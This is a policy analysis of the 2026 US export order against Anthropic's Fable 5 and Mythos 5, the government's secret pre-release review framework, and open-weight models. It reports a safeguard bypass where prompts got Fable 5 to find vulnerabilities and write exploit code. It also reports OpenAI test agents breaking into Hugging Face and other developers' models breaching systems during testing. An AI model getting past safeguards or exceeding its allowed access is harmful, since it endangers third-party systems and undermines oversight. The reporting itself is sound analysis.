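On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had restricted a separate, earlier model, Mythos Preview, in April. Officials and reporters often called all three "Mythos", so it can be hard to tell which model's safeguards they meant.

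At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export the two models to any destination or release them to any "foreign person" anywhere. That included foreigners on work visas in the United States, but not permanent residents. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

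Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running (Fortune, 2026).

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, the exemption also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, but only for Mythos 5.

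The version with fewer safeguards came back first. A plausible reason is that officials could check a list of about a hundred institutions, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone and its safety depended on the disputed safeguards. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with an added safeguard.

### Two accounts of the bypass

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers used prompts that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

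Rozenshtein summarises the administration's version, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks called the finding grave and compared it to a working cyber weapon. He said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the export control was a reluctant last resort. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an official gave a similar account but added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Anthropic could repair a safeguard in days, but that would not remove this second reason for the control, which only the government could resolve.

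Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that Lutnick's letter had given no details of the security concern. It also said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

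Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it can't show what else the technique might have uncovered with more effort. Anthropic's first statement also hadn't mentioned the exploit code. Officials who heard on a Friday that someone had bypassed the safeguards of a very capable hacking model couldn't know how much the method would let people do. A short suspension to find out would have been defensible.

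Still, the way the dispute ended supports Anthropic on the main point. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic says can find the same flaws. Officials would hardly have accepted that arrangement if they had thought those flaws amounted to a weapon. They may have worried more about what Fable 5 could do once someone got past its safeguards. But Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

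The accounts also differ on what happened before the letter. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Officials say they asked Anthropic to hold the models back. Both could be true if the approval came before Amazon's report and the request came after it. Anthropic does not mention such a request in either of its two public accounts.

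Some observers suspect a different motive. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A federal judge found in August that this was illegal punishment for criticising the government (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman) lists another theory, that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company.

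None of this proves that Lutnick acted out of spite. The ruling concerned another department and another law, and Commerce dropped its order within three weeks, which it might not have done if it had wanted to punish the company. But because the government had already punished a company unlawfully, it needed to explain this order unusually well, and Lutnick explained very little in his letter.

### Evidence from a business partner

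Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, according to press reports relayed in News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power and sells its models to cloud customers. It also develops its own models.

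Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic's best model went off the market, which makes its warning more believable than a warning from a company that was only a rival. But as a competitor, Amazon could also gain from Anthropic's trouble, and as a supplier and shareholder, it might have wanted to remind Anthropic of its influence. There is no public evidence that Amazon acted on any of these motives or that it asked for an export control.

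The government will often depend on such sources. Finding a serious bypass takes skilled researchers and extensive access to the model, and the companies with both are mostly the developer's partners, large customers and rivals. If officials ignored them, they would miss real dangers. Officials can treat a report as a tip to investigate before they act on it. A rival chooses which model to attack, so its report could be true but misleading if the same method works as well on its own product. Officials would need to reproduce the finding, try it on comparable models, ask the reporting company about its financial interests and let the developer respond.

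It isn't clear how much of this Commerce did before 12 June. Anthropic did not publish its comparison with other models until 30 June. If Commerce had run the same comparison first, it would have known whether the danger was specific to Fable 5 or the order singled out one of several similar products.

### Is using a model the same as receiving it?

A customer of a hosted model gets only its answers. BIS's advisory opinions had treated this kind of remote use as a service outside the regulations for well over a decade, but Lutnick's letter treated it as an export.

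Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have meant to control. The model's weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. The Diffusion Rule's unenforced entry for weights was still in the regulations at the time. But a control on weights would have affected only the foreign employees who handle them, not ordinary users.

A model's outputs might also count as technology if, for example, an answer helps someone build a controlled hacking tool. Lutnick didn't rely on this theory. He named the models rather than any kind of answer, and Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that he didn't identify any controlled item that the models were necessary for.

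That leaves use of the model, which is what the order stopped. To treat use by a foreigner inside the United States as an export, the government would have to show a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling such use a release stretches the term considerably. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a release has to reveal the technology, and that briefly seeing an item or having potential access to it isn't necessarily enough. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees none of its weights, architecture or source code.

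Commerce's best reply is probably that access makes distillation possible, which Anthropic has often complained about. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. Showing someone object code doesn't legally count as releasing the source code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source from it. The comparison works well for a customer who asks a few questions and less well for a laboratory that sends millions to build a copy, but the order didn't distinguish between them.

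The same essay suggests that Anthropic might have claimed the exemption for published software. This seems less promising, because Anthropic had let the public use Fable 5 without publishing it. Treasury's sanctions law is easier to apply to services, and the government already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But it protects "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers, and it has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

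### A worldwide order from a rule about a few countries

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, including section 4817 of ECRA, which deals with emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

The statute, as published on GovInfo, allows interim controls by letter on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out a process of public notice and comment. If a technology must go through that process first, the letter was premature, since nobody has pointed to a public proceeding that identified Anthropic's models. Commerce could answer that interim controls are meant for emergencies that arise before the process is complete.

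The stricter reading fits the words better. It also leaves a use for the interim power, because a letter could still cover the months between identifying a technology and publishing detailed rules for it. Within a week, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the public process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

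The other ground was section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military intelligence. A 2024 copy from BIS lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that these countries' military intelligence services will get the item, according to PocketLaw's *Section 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*.

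The risk was real, since a Chinese state-sponsored group had misused Anthropic's coding agent the year before. A ban limited to users in China and Russia would be easy to evade, because an intelligence officer can open an account through a front company in a friendly country. This is the strongest argument for a broad order, and it resembles the reasoning behind the worldwide chip rules.

But Lutnick's order required a licence for every foreigner, including a British hospital and a Canadian lawyer, which is hard to call a set of specific exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce normally uses is-informed letters to stop sales to particular customers, such as a Chinese chipmaker. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the government had facts to support a worry about foreign intelligence services, but they know of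 no earlier case in which such a worry justified requiring a licence for all countries and all uses. If a possible front company anywhere is enough to justify that requirement, the regulation's list of countries no longer limits where Commerce can impose one.

### The lawsuit

On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the directive and to stop its enforcement while the case was pending. Legion, a San Jose company founded in 2024, sells software that drafts court documents and had built it partly on Fable 5. It also employs Canadians who work from Canada.

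Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. It also claimed that the model and its answers were protected informational materials. It called the harm "existential", arguing that a young AI company can't recover the time it loses to competitors. That may be exaggerated for an outage that lasted less than three weeks, but nobody knew on 23 June how long it would last.

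No judge ruled on any of this. Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government lifted the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). Anthropic wasn't a party to the case and did not sue over the directive itself. It was negotiating with the department that could restore its product, and a lawsuit might have slowed the talks.

So the government's theory remains untested. The Commerce Department can send a similar letter to another developer, whose lawyers will have good arguments but no precedent to cite. If the next order also lasts only a few weeks, it may end before a court can decide whether it was lawful.

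### Customers and foreign staff

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people". The model had been out for three days, so the figure presumably includes everyone who could have used it. Companies that had moved work to Fable 5 had to go back to an older model or switch to a competitor.

Checking nationality would have solved only part of the problem. Many businesses build a model into their own products or internal tools, so Anthropic may see only one corporate account for thousands of users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warned that customers might need their own controls. A bank's automated agent could send a foreign employee's request to a controlled model without anyone at the bank choosing to export anything. To prevent this, the bank would need to know the immigration status of everyone whose work might reach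 the model.

The order shut Anthropic's foreign engineers out of a system that some of them had helped build. Rozenshtein points out that the engineers shut out might include the researchers needed to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories as high as 70%, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of those engineers. This overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents and the order didn't apply to them. Even so, losing, say, a fifth of its engineers overnight would be a serious problem for a laboratory, and researchers on temporary visas have learned that a letter can suspend their jobs.

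Project Glasswing's foreign partners also lost out, because the 26 June approval covered only American institutions. On 30 June, after the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government over access for the other partners, including those abroad. Officials therefore still had a say in who could use Mythos 5 after giving up their legal means of controlling access.

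### Why allies look for substitutes

Woodward and Rogoyski think the main lesson for other governments is that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries had no warning on 12 June and no remedy in their contracts. If they come to rely on frontier models to defend hospitals or power grids, a similar withdrawal in a few years would do more harm than the one in 2026. Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, compares American control over frontier models to China's control over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz.

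Europe has been through something like this with satellite navigation. The US military built GPS and let civilians everywhere use it, but deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so that a position could be wrong by about 100 metres. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000. European governments still approved development of their own system, Galileo, in 2002, because airlines, ships and telephone networks were coming to depend on a signal that a foreign military controlled. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites wouldn't be able to degrade the signal in this way. Europe kept building Galileo, which offered its first services in December 2016.

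The Europeans committed to Galileo after the restriction on GPS had ended and service had improved, because the United States still controlled the system. For the same reason, the return of Fable 5 on 1 July is unlikely to reassure allied governments. They have seen that the Commerce Department can interrupt access, and they have no promise that it won't do so again.

Copying Galileo would be much harder with AI, though. A navigation system that works well in one decade is still useful in the next, so Europe could take fourteen years over Galileo. The best AI model is out of date within months, and its successor costs far more to build. Woodward and Rogoyski add that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. They therefore advise smaller states to run models on their own hardware, pool resources with neighbours, keep open-weight models in reserve and negotiate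 guarantees of access. Of these measures, a guarantee from Washington would help most with access to the best models, but it would need to bind officials even in an emergency, because that is when they would most want to break it.

Foreign suppliers quickly tried to benefit from the order. Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk, and the Chinese company Z.ai promoted an open-weight model it released the day after the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser present these launches as the market's response. But Z.ai must have built its model well before 12 June, so the order could only have changed how the company advertised it.

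### What the order achieved and what it lacked

Within hours, the order took a model the government considered dangerous out of use worldwide. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, but Anthropic's servers were a very effective one. The government could not have done the same with an open-weight model. Although the order was aimed at foreigners, it also cut off access for every American.

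Besides the new classifier, Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, computing power for government research, and prompt warning of serious bypasses. Some of this continued work that had begun nearly two years earlier. These commitments are useful because an agency that can test a model thoroughly before release has less need to recall it afterwards. But Commerce obtained them while it was keeping the company's best product off the market. In August five senators asked what legal authority officials have when they press a company to modify a model under threat of an export control (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

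Nobody outside the government knew what standard Fable 5 had failed. Anthropic argued that if any narrow bypass justified a recall, every developer would have to stop releasing models, because perfect safeguards don't exist. It has since been drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would rate a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. Officials could adopt a similar scale, but they should set the threshold for action themselves, since the companies drafting it would all prefer a high one.

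Anthropic also had too little notice to do more than switch the models off. Such short notice would have been justified if criminals had been using Fable 5 to attack hospitals, when even 90 minutes would have been too long to wait, but the public record shows no such attack. With two or three days, Anthropic might have blocked the reported technique, or sent all security questions to an older model while it worked on a repair. Either step would have addressed the danger for both American and foreign users, and customers could have kept using Fable 5 for work such as writing contracts or analysing sales.

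A right of appeal matters more when an agency acts this fast, because mistakes are more likely. The senators asked how a company could present technical evidence, how long a decision would take and who would reconsider it. ECRA exempts most Commerce decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, so a challenger has to make the harder argument that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic's practical option was to persuade Lutnick, who had signed the letter.

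## Can government review before release work without a statute?

The export order of June 2026 took a model away from customers who were already using it. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order meant to let officials examine such models before release. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't require a private company to hand over a model, so the review works only if companies want to take part or fear the consequences of refusing.

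Several developers had already agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to their models, under voluntary agreements the administration announced on 5 May, according to the accounting firm EY. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reported that a draft of the executive order, leaked later that month, would have asked for access up to 90 days before wider release. Trump called off the signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The version he signed on 2 June asks for access up to 30 days before wider release.

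### The order of 2 June

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon (which it calls the Department of War) 60 days to set up the review. The Pentagon acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, and Homeland Security acts through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Commerce, whose CAISI did the earlier testing, has only a consulting role.

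The departments first had to build a classified benchmark of how good a model is at advanced cyber work and set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

They also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so they can protect systems such as power grids and banks.

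The order's 30 days end when the partners get the model, although press accounts often describe them as ending with public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners then have exclusive access, so a developer that followed every step could wait well over a month to sell to the public.

Under section 3(c), none of this can be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quotes a White House post that also denied it was overseeing all new models. But section 5 leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, so Commerce could still demand an export licence under ECRA, and it did so ten days later. Section 5 also gives companies no enforceable rights, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't sue under the order.

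A separate part of the order created a voluntary clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws. The White House launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), it relies on a 2015 law that gives legal protections to companies that share information about cyber threats. Congress had extended that law only to 30 September 2026, and a senior official admitted that without another extension the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

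### GPT-5.6 and its two-week wait

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through much the same steps before the framework was finished. OpenAI previewed the model to officials in June. The administration then asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved organisations, according to press reports cited by the law firm HSF Kramer. OpenAI agreed and told the government which partners were taking part. The arrangement became public on 25 and 26 June, and everyone else got the model on 9 July.

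OpenAI's consent was arguably not entirely free. When the request became public, Anthropic's two best models had been under an export order for nearly two weeks, so OpenAI could see what might happen to a company that displeased the Commerce Department. OpenAI may also have wanted the review, since officials who have already examined a model are less likely to issue an order after customers have started using it.

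OpenAI lost less by delaying GPT-5.6 than it usually would have, because Anthropic's Fable 5 was off the market until 1 July and customers could buy it for only about eight days of the wait. A developer asked to hold back a model while its main rival was selling freely would lose more.

The public doesn't know what the government learned from GPT-5.6 or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Two weeks is also a short time for partners to repair their software. In Project Glasswing, where Anthropic gave defenders early access to a model, partners found flaws much faster than they could fix them.

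### A framework in seven unpublished pages

A White House official said the framework was complete by its deadline of 1 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. The order had told agencies to design the framework with developers, but people familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the details before that day (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*).

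Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed at those meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covers models that have state-of-the-art abilities, pose national security risks and are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's 30 days, officials from several offices review the model, which has to stay in a high-security environment with limited access and detailed logs of who uses it. The framework excludes open-weight models, although a review before release would be especially useful for them because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

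Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results, or even say that a review took place. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and that the process was "productive". Google said it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. Both statements show that leading companies cooperate, but not how demanding the review is.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. The government agreed later that month to respond, but on 30 October it refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports that the government withheld 30 records totalling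 60 pages and describes the government's list of them.

The list includes the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and another 28 records, almost all emails, that told AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest of those records is dated 25 June, so officials were clearing partners about five weeks before the framework was finished. Protect Democracy had also asked for records of the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The government identified only one, a draft executive order from 24 May that includes discussion with government lawyers, and withheld that too.

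It justified the refusals on grounds including national security, confidential business information and the privacy of internal deliberations. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether those grounds are valid. Since October, the government has published dates for a separate agreement with companies and advice on AI incidents, but not the framework.

### Is it a licence?

Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*. Allen (2026) goes further in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them.

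A licensing requirement makes it illegal to act without permission. The order creates no such rule, and there is no public case of officials using the framework to forbid a general release. Early access is closer to licensing. When an official emails a developer a list of cleared partners, the developer would be taking a risk by giving the model to a company that isn't on it, even if no law forbids that.

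Whether a company cooperates depends on what it expects to happen if it refuses. Suppose the review would delay a release at a cost of D, and an export order after release would cost L in lost sales and angry customers. Suppose also that the company thinks the chance of such an order is r if it refuses and c if it cooperates. If it cares only about money, it cooperates when (r − c) × L is greater than D.

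In an invented example, the delay costs the company $100 million (D) and an export order costs it $500 million (L). The chance of an order is 30% if the company refuses review and 5% if it cooperates, so cooperating cuts its expected loss from an order by $125 million, more than the delay costs. But if officials would still have a 15% chance of punishing a company that cooperated, the saving falls to $75 million and the company does better to refuse.

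Anthropic had shown the government its models before release and worked with officials on the risks, according to HSF Kramer, but still received an export order three days after launch. The order probably raised every developer's estimate of r, which encourages them to cooperate, but it also raised their estimate of c. Companies have less reason to take part if officials use the threat unpredictably than if officials reserve it for companies that refuse.

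The calculation leaves out some benefits of cooperating, such as free tests by government experts who know about threats the company doesn't. It also assumes that an export order would hold up in court. No court has ruled on the legal theory behind the June order, so a company willing to sue might think the threat is weaker than it looks. But it would lose sales while the case lasted.

### The government as a customer

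The government that reviews models for safety also wants to use them. The clearest conflict so far arose when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully automated killing. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage or spying. HSF Kramer reports that the government also proposed contract terms that would let it use the AI tools it buys as it likes. Those terms were still a proposal in late June.

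Anthropic challenged the designation in court and won in August. But one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so it doesn't settle what the Pentagon may do to another supplier that sets similar limits.

Within a few months, one part of the government punished Anthropic for keeping too many limits on its models, and another took the models off the market because their safeguards were too weak. These positions can be consistent, since governments often want a weapon for their own forces and want to keep it from everyone else. But a company dealing with both parts of the government can't tell whether a review is about the model's safety, or whether offering the military more generous contract terms would make the review easier. There is no public evidence of such a trade.

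The order makes this problem worse by giving the main decision to the NSA's director. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the department that fought Anthropic over its contract also decides which Anthropic models are covered. The agency would also benefit from up to 30 days of early access, because a model that finds unknown software flaws can help it repair American systems or break into foreign ones.

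The government has a good defensive reason to want early access. HSF Kramer cites a press report that Anthropic's Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, and officials would want to fix those before the public got a similar tool. The order also calls for restrictions on how the government uses a model during review. The unpublished framework might specify whether those restrictions rule out spying. CAISI, which has no intelligence or military role, would have been a more neutral choice to designate models, with the NSA advising it on classified threats.

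### Harm before anyone releases a model

A review at release can't prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

The agents were being used only internally, so a decision about release could not have stopped them. OpenAI had put GPT-5.6 through a staged release days before, but that process didn't cover the company's internal tests.

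Other developers have had similar accidents. Anthropic confirmed three breaches by its models, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). In August, Meta became the third major developer to disclose that a model had broken into another company's systems during safety testing, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

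The June order would let a developer consult the government about a model still in development. But at the August meetings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible. That timing makes sense if the aim is to test the product the public will get, with its final safeguards. By the time the government first sees a model, though, the company may have been running it for months, sometimes with its safeguards turned down for tests.

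ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices that the government published in October for incidents during training and evaluation. They advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agents are contained before work resumes, and notify the government. These practices fit the Hugging Face case better than a review before release would, but they are voluntary.

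### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also covers training. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, signed it on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell many of these companies' models to their own cloud customers, didn't sign.

The document is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to access systems without authorization. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems. An outside auditor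 examines the monitoring and the team's work, and an independent committee of the board reads the audit reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

Good controls of this kind might have caught OpenAI's agents in July before they reached Hugging Face. But the Accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and a company that breaks it would not be fined or barred from operating. Its promises could still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. If a company publicly promised an audit and skipped it, the commission could ask whether the promise was deceptive.

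Implementation had barely started by December. On 3 December officials met the six companies and the White House announced the first dates, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
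| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 (the companies "will aim to") |

The dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but they don't make the controls stricter. Each company hires its own auditor, who will want to keep the client, and the reported terms don't require anyone to publish the audit. Meeting the January deadline for "minimum internal standards" will mean little until someone defines the minimum.

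### What speed is worth

The informal approach is fast. The White House had a written framework 60 days after the order. By comparison, the Remote Access Security Act, a narrow bill with wide support, was still pending in the Senate ten months after the House passed it. The NSA can also change its threshold as models improve, without a year of drafting and public comment.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable too. When BIS published exact limits for chips, Nvidia designed new chips that fell just under them. A developer that knew the government's cyber tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. A public list of the companies with early access to a powerful hacking model would also help foreign spies choose targets.

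None of this explains why the government is hiding the definitions, the procedure for challenging a decision, or the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Officials have already shown the framework to a group of companies. Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right have asked the White House to publish it. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the R Street Institute, which usually favours lighter regulation.

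Secret rules also put some companies at a disadvantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and the critics in Nolan's article worry that Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start. The advantage is real but smaller than these complaints suggest, because many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework and avoid the delay. Companies about to cross the threshold are worst off, because they may have to decide whether to submit a model under rules they have never seen.

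Choosing partners leaves more room for favouritism. A security company that gets a model like Astra weeks before its competitors can find flaws they can't, and use that to win customers. If officials left out a company because its owner had criticised the president, the company would have no published standard to point to and might never learn it had been considered. The open-weight exemption raises a similar suspicion. Jensen Huang, who was then running Nvidia and supports open models, met Trump and Lutnick the week before officials presented the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). There is no evidence that he asked for the exemption, and officials had other reasons to exempt open models, but because their reasoning is secret, outsiders can't rule out that he did.

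The White House could fix much of this without Congress. It could publish the seven pages with the sensitive tests removed, set out how partners qualify, and give rejected companies written reasons. Only a statute could force an unwilling developer to submit a model for review, which is why some senators want mandatory reviews. A statute would also be harder to undo. The next president can cancel the framework without Congress, much as this administration dropped its predecessor's chip rule.

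## Do controls hold when similar models can be downloaded or copied?

The White House framework leaves out open-weight models, and an order like the one of June 2026 could not switch one off. Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. If a ministry then told Moonshot to take the weights down, the company could delete its own copy and ask download sites to delete theirs, but anyone who already had the file could keep running and sharing it. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* predicts that any such withdrawal would have no practical effect for that reason. The licence can forbid some uses, but Moonshot can't see how others use the model on their own servers.

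When similar models can be downloaded or copied, a government gains less by controlling a closed model. A hostile user who can't get the newest American model will use the best substitute, so the benefit of the control is roughly the difference in capability between the two, for as long as that difference lasts.

### Why companies give their models away

Publishing weights after paying to train them makes more sense for a company that is behind. Buyers won't pay top prices for the third-best model, so the company gives up less revenue than Anthropic or OpenAI would, and it gains users quickly. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes Chinese developers as fast followers that gave up revenue and gained trust, brand recognition and worldwide adoption. They can still sell hosted access, and K3 is so large that few customers will want to run it themselves.

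A free model also pushes down what rivals can charge. Yoon argued in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* in March 2025 that nobody could sell AI as an exclusive product once free models were equally good. That hasn't happened yet. Anthropic earned more than three times as much in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, so customers evidently still find its products worth paying for.

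American chip limits gave Chinese companies another reason to publish their models' weights. A developer short of processors can't serve millions of foreign customers from its own data centres, but if it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own processors. Outside programmers also improve the model for free.

Yoon expected some of these companies to restrict access eventually because they would need the revenue. By April 2026, Alibaba had kept its best model closed for the first time. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai continued to publish theirs, so Transpacifica thinks Alibaba was following its own strategy rather than a government order.

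Open weights have public benefits too. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to anyone, and no foreign government can cut off its access. But publication also brings b, the company's share of any harm in the release formula, close to zero. If a gang modifies a copy and runs it on its own machines, the victims will struggle to trace the damage to a developer in Beijing.

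### The encryption precedent

The US government has tried before to control exports of something anyone can copy. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies that wanted to sell abroad generally had to limit the secret key to 40 bits, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1995, a French researcher with access to spare computers took eight days to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser. American customers could have 128-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key.

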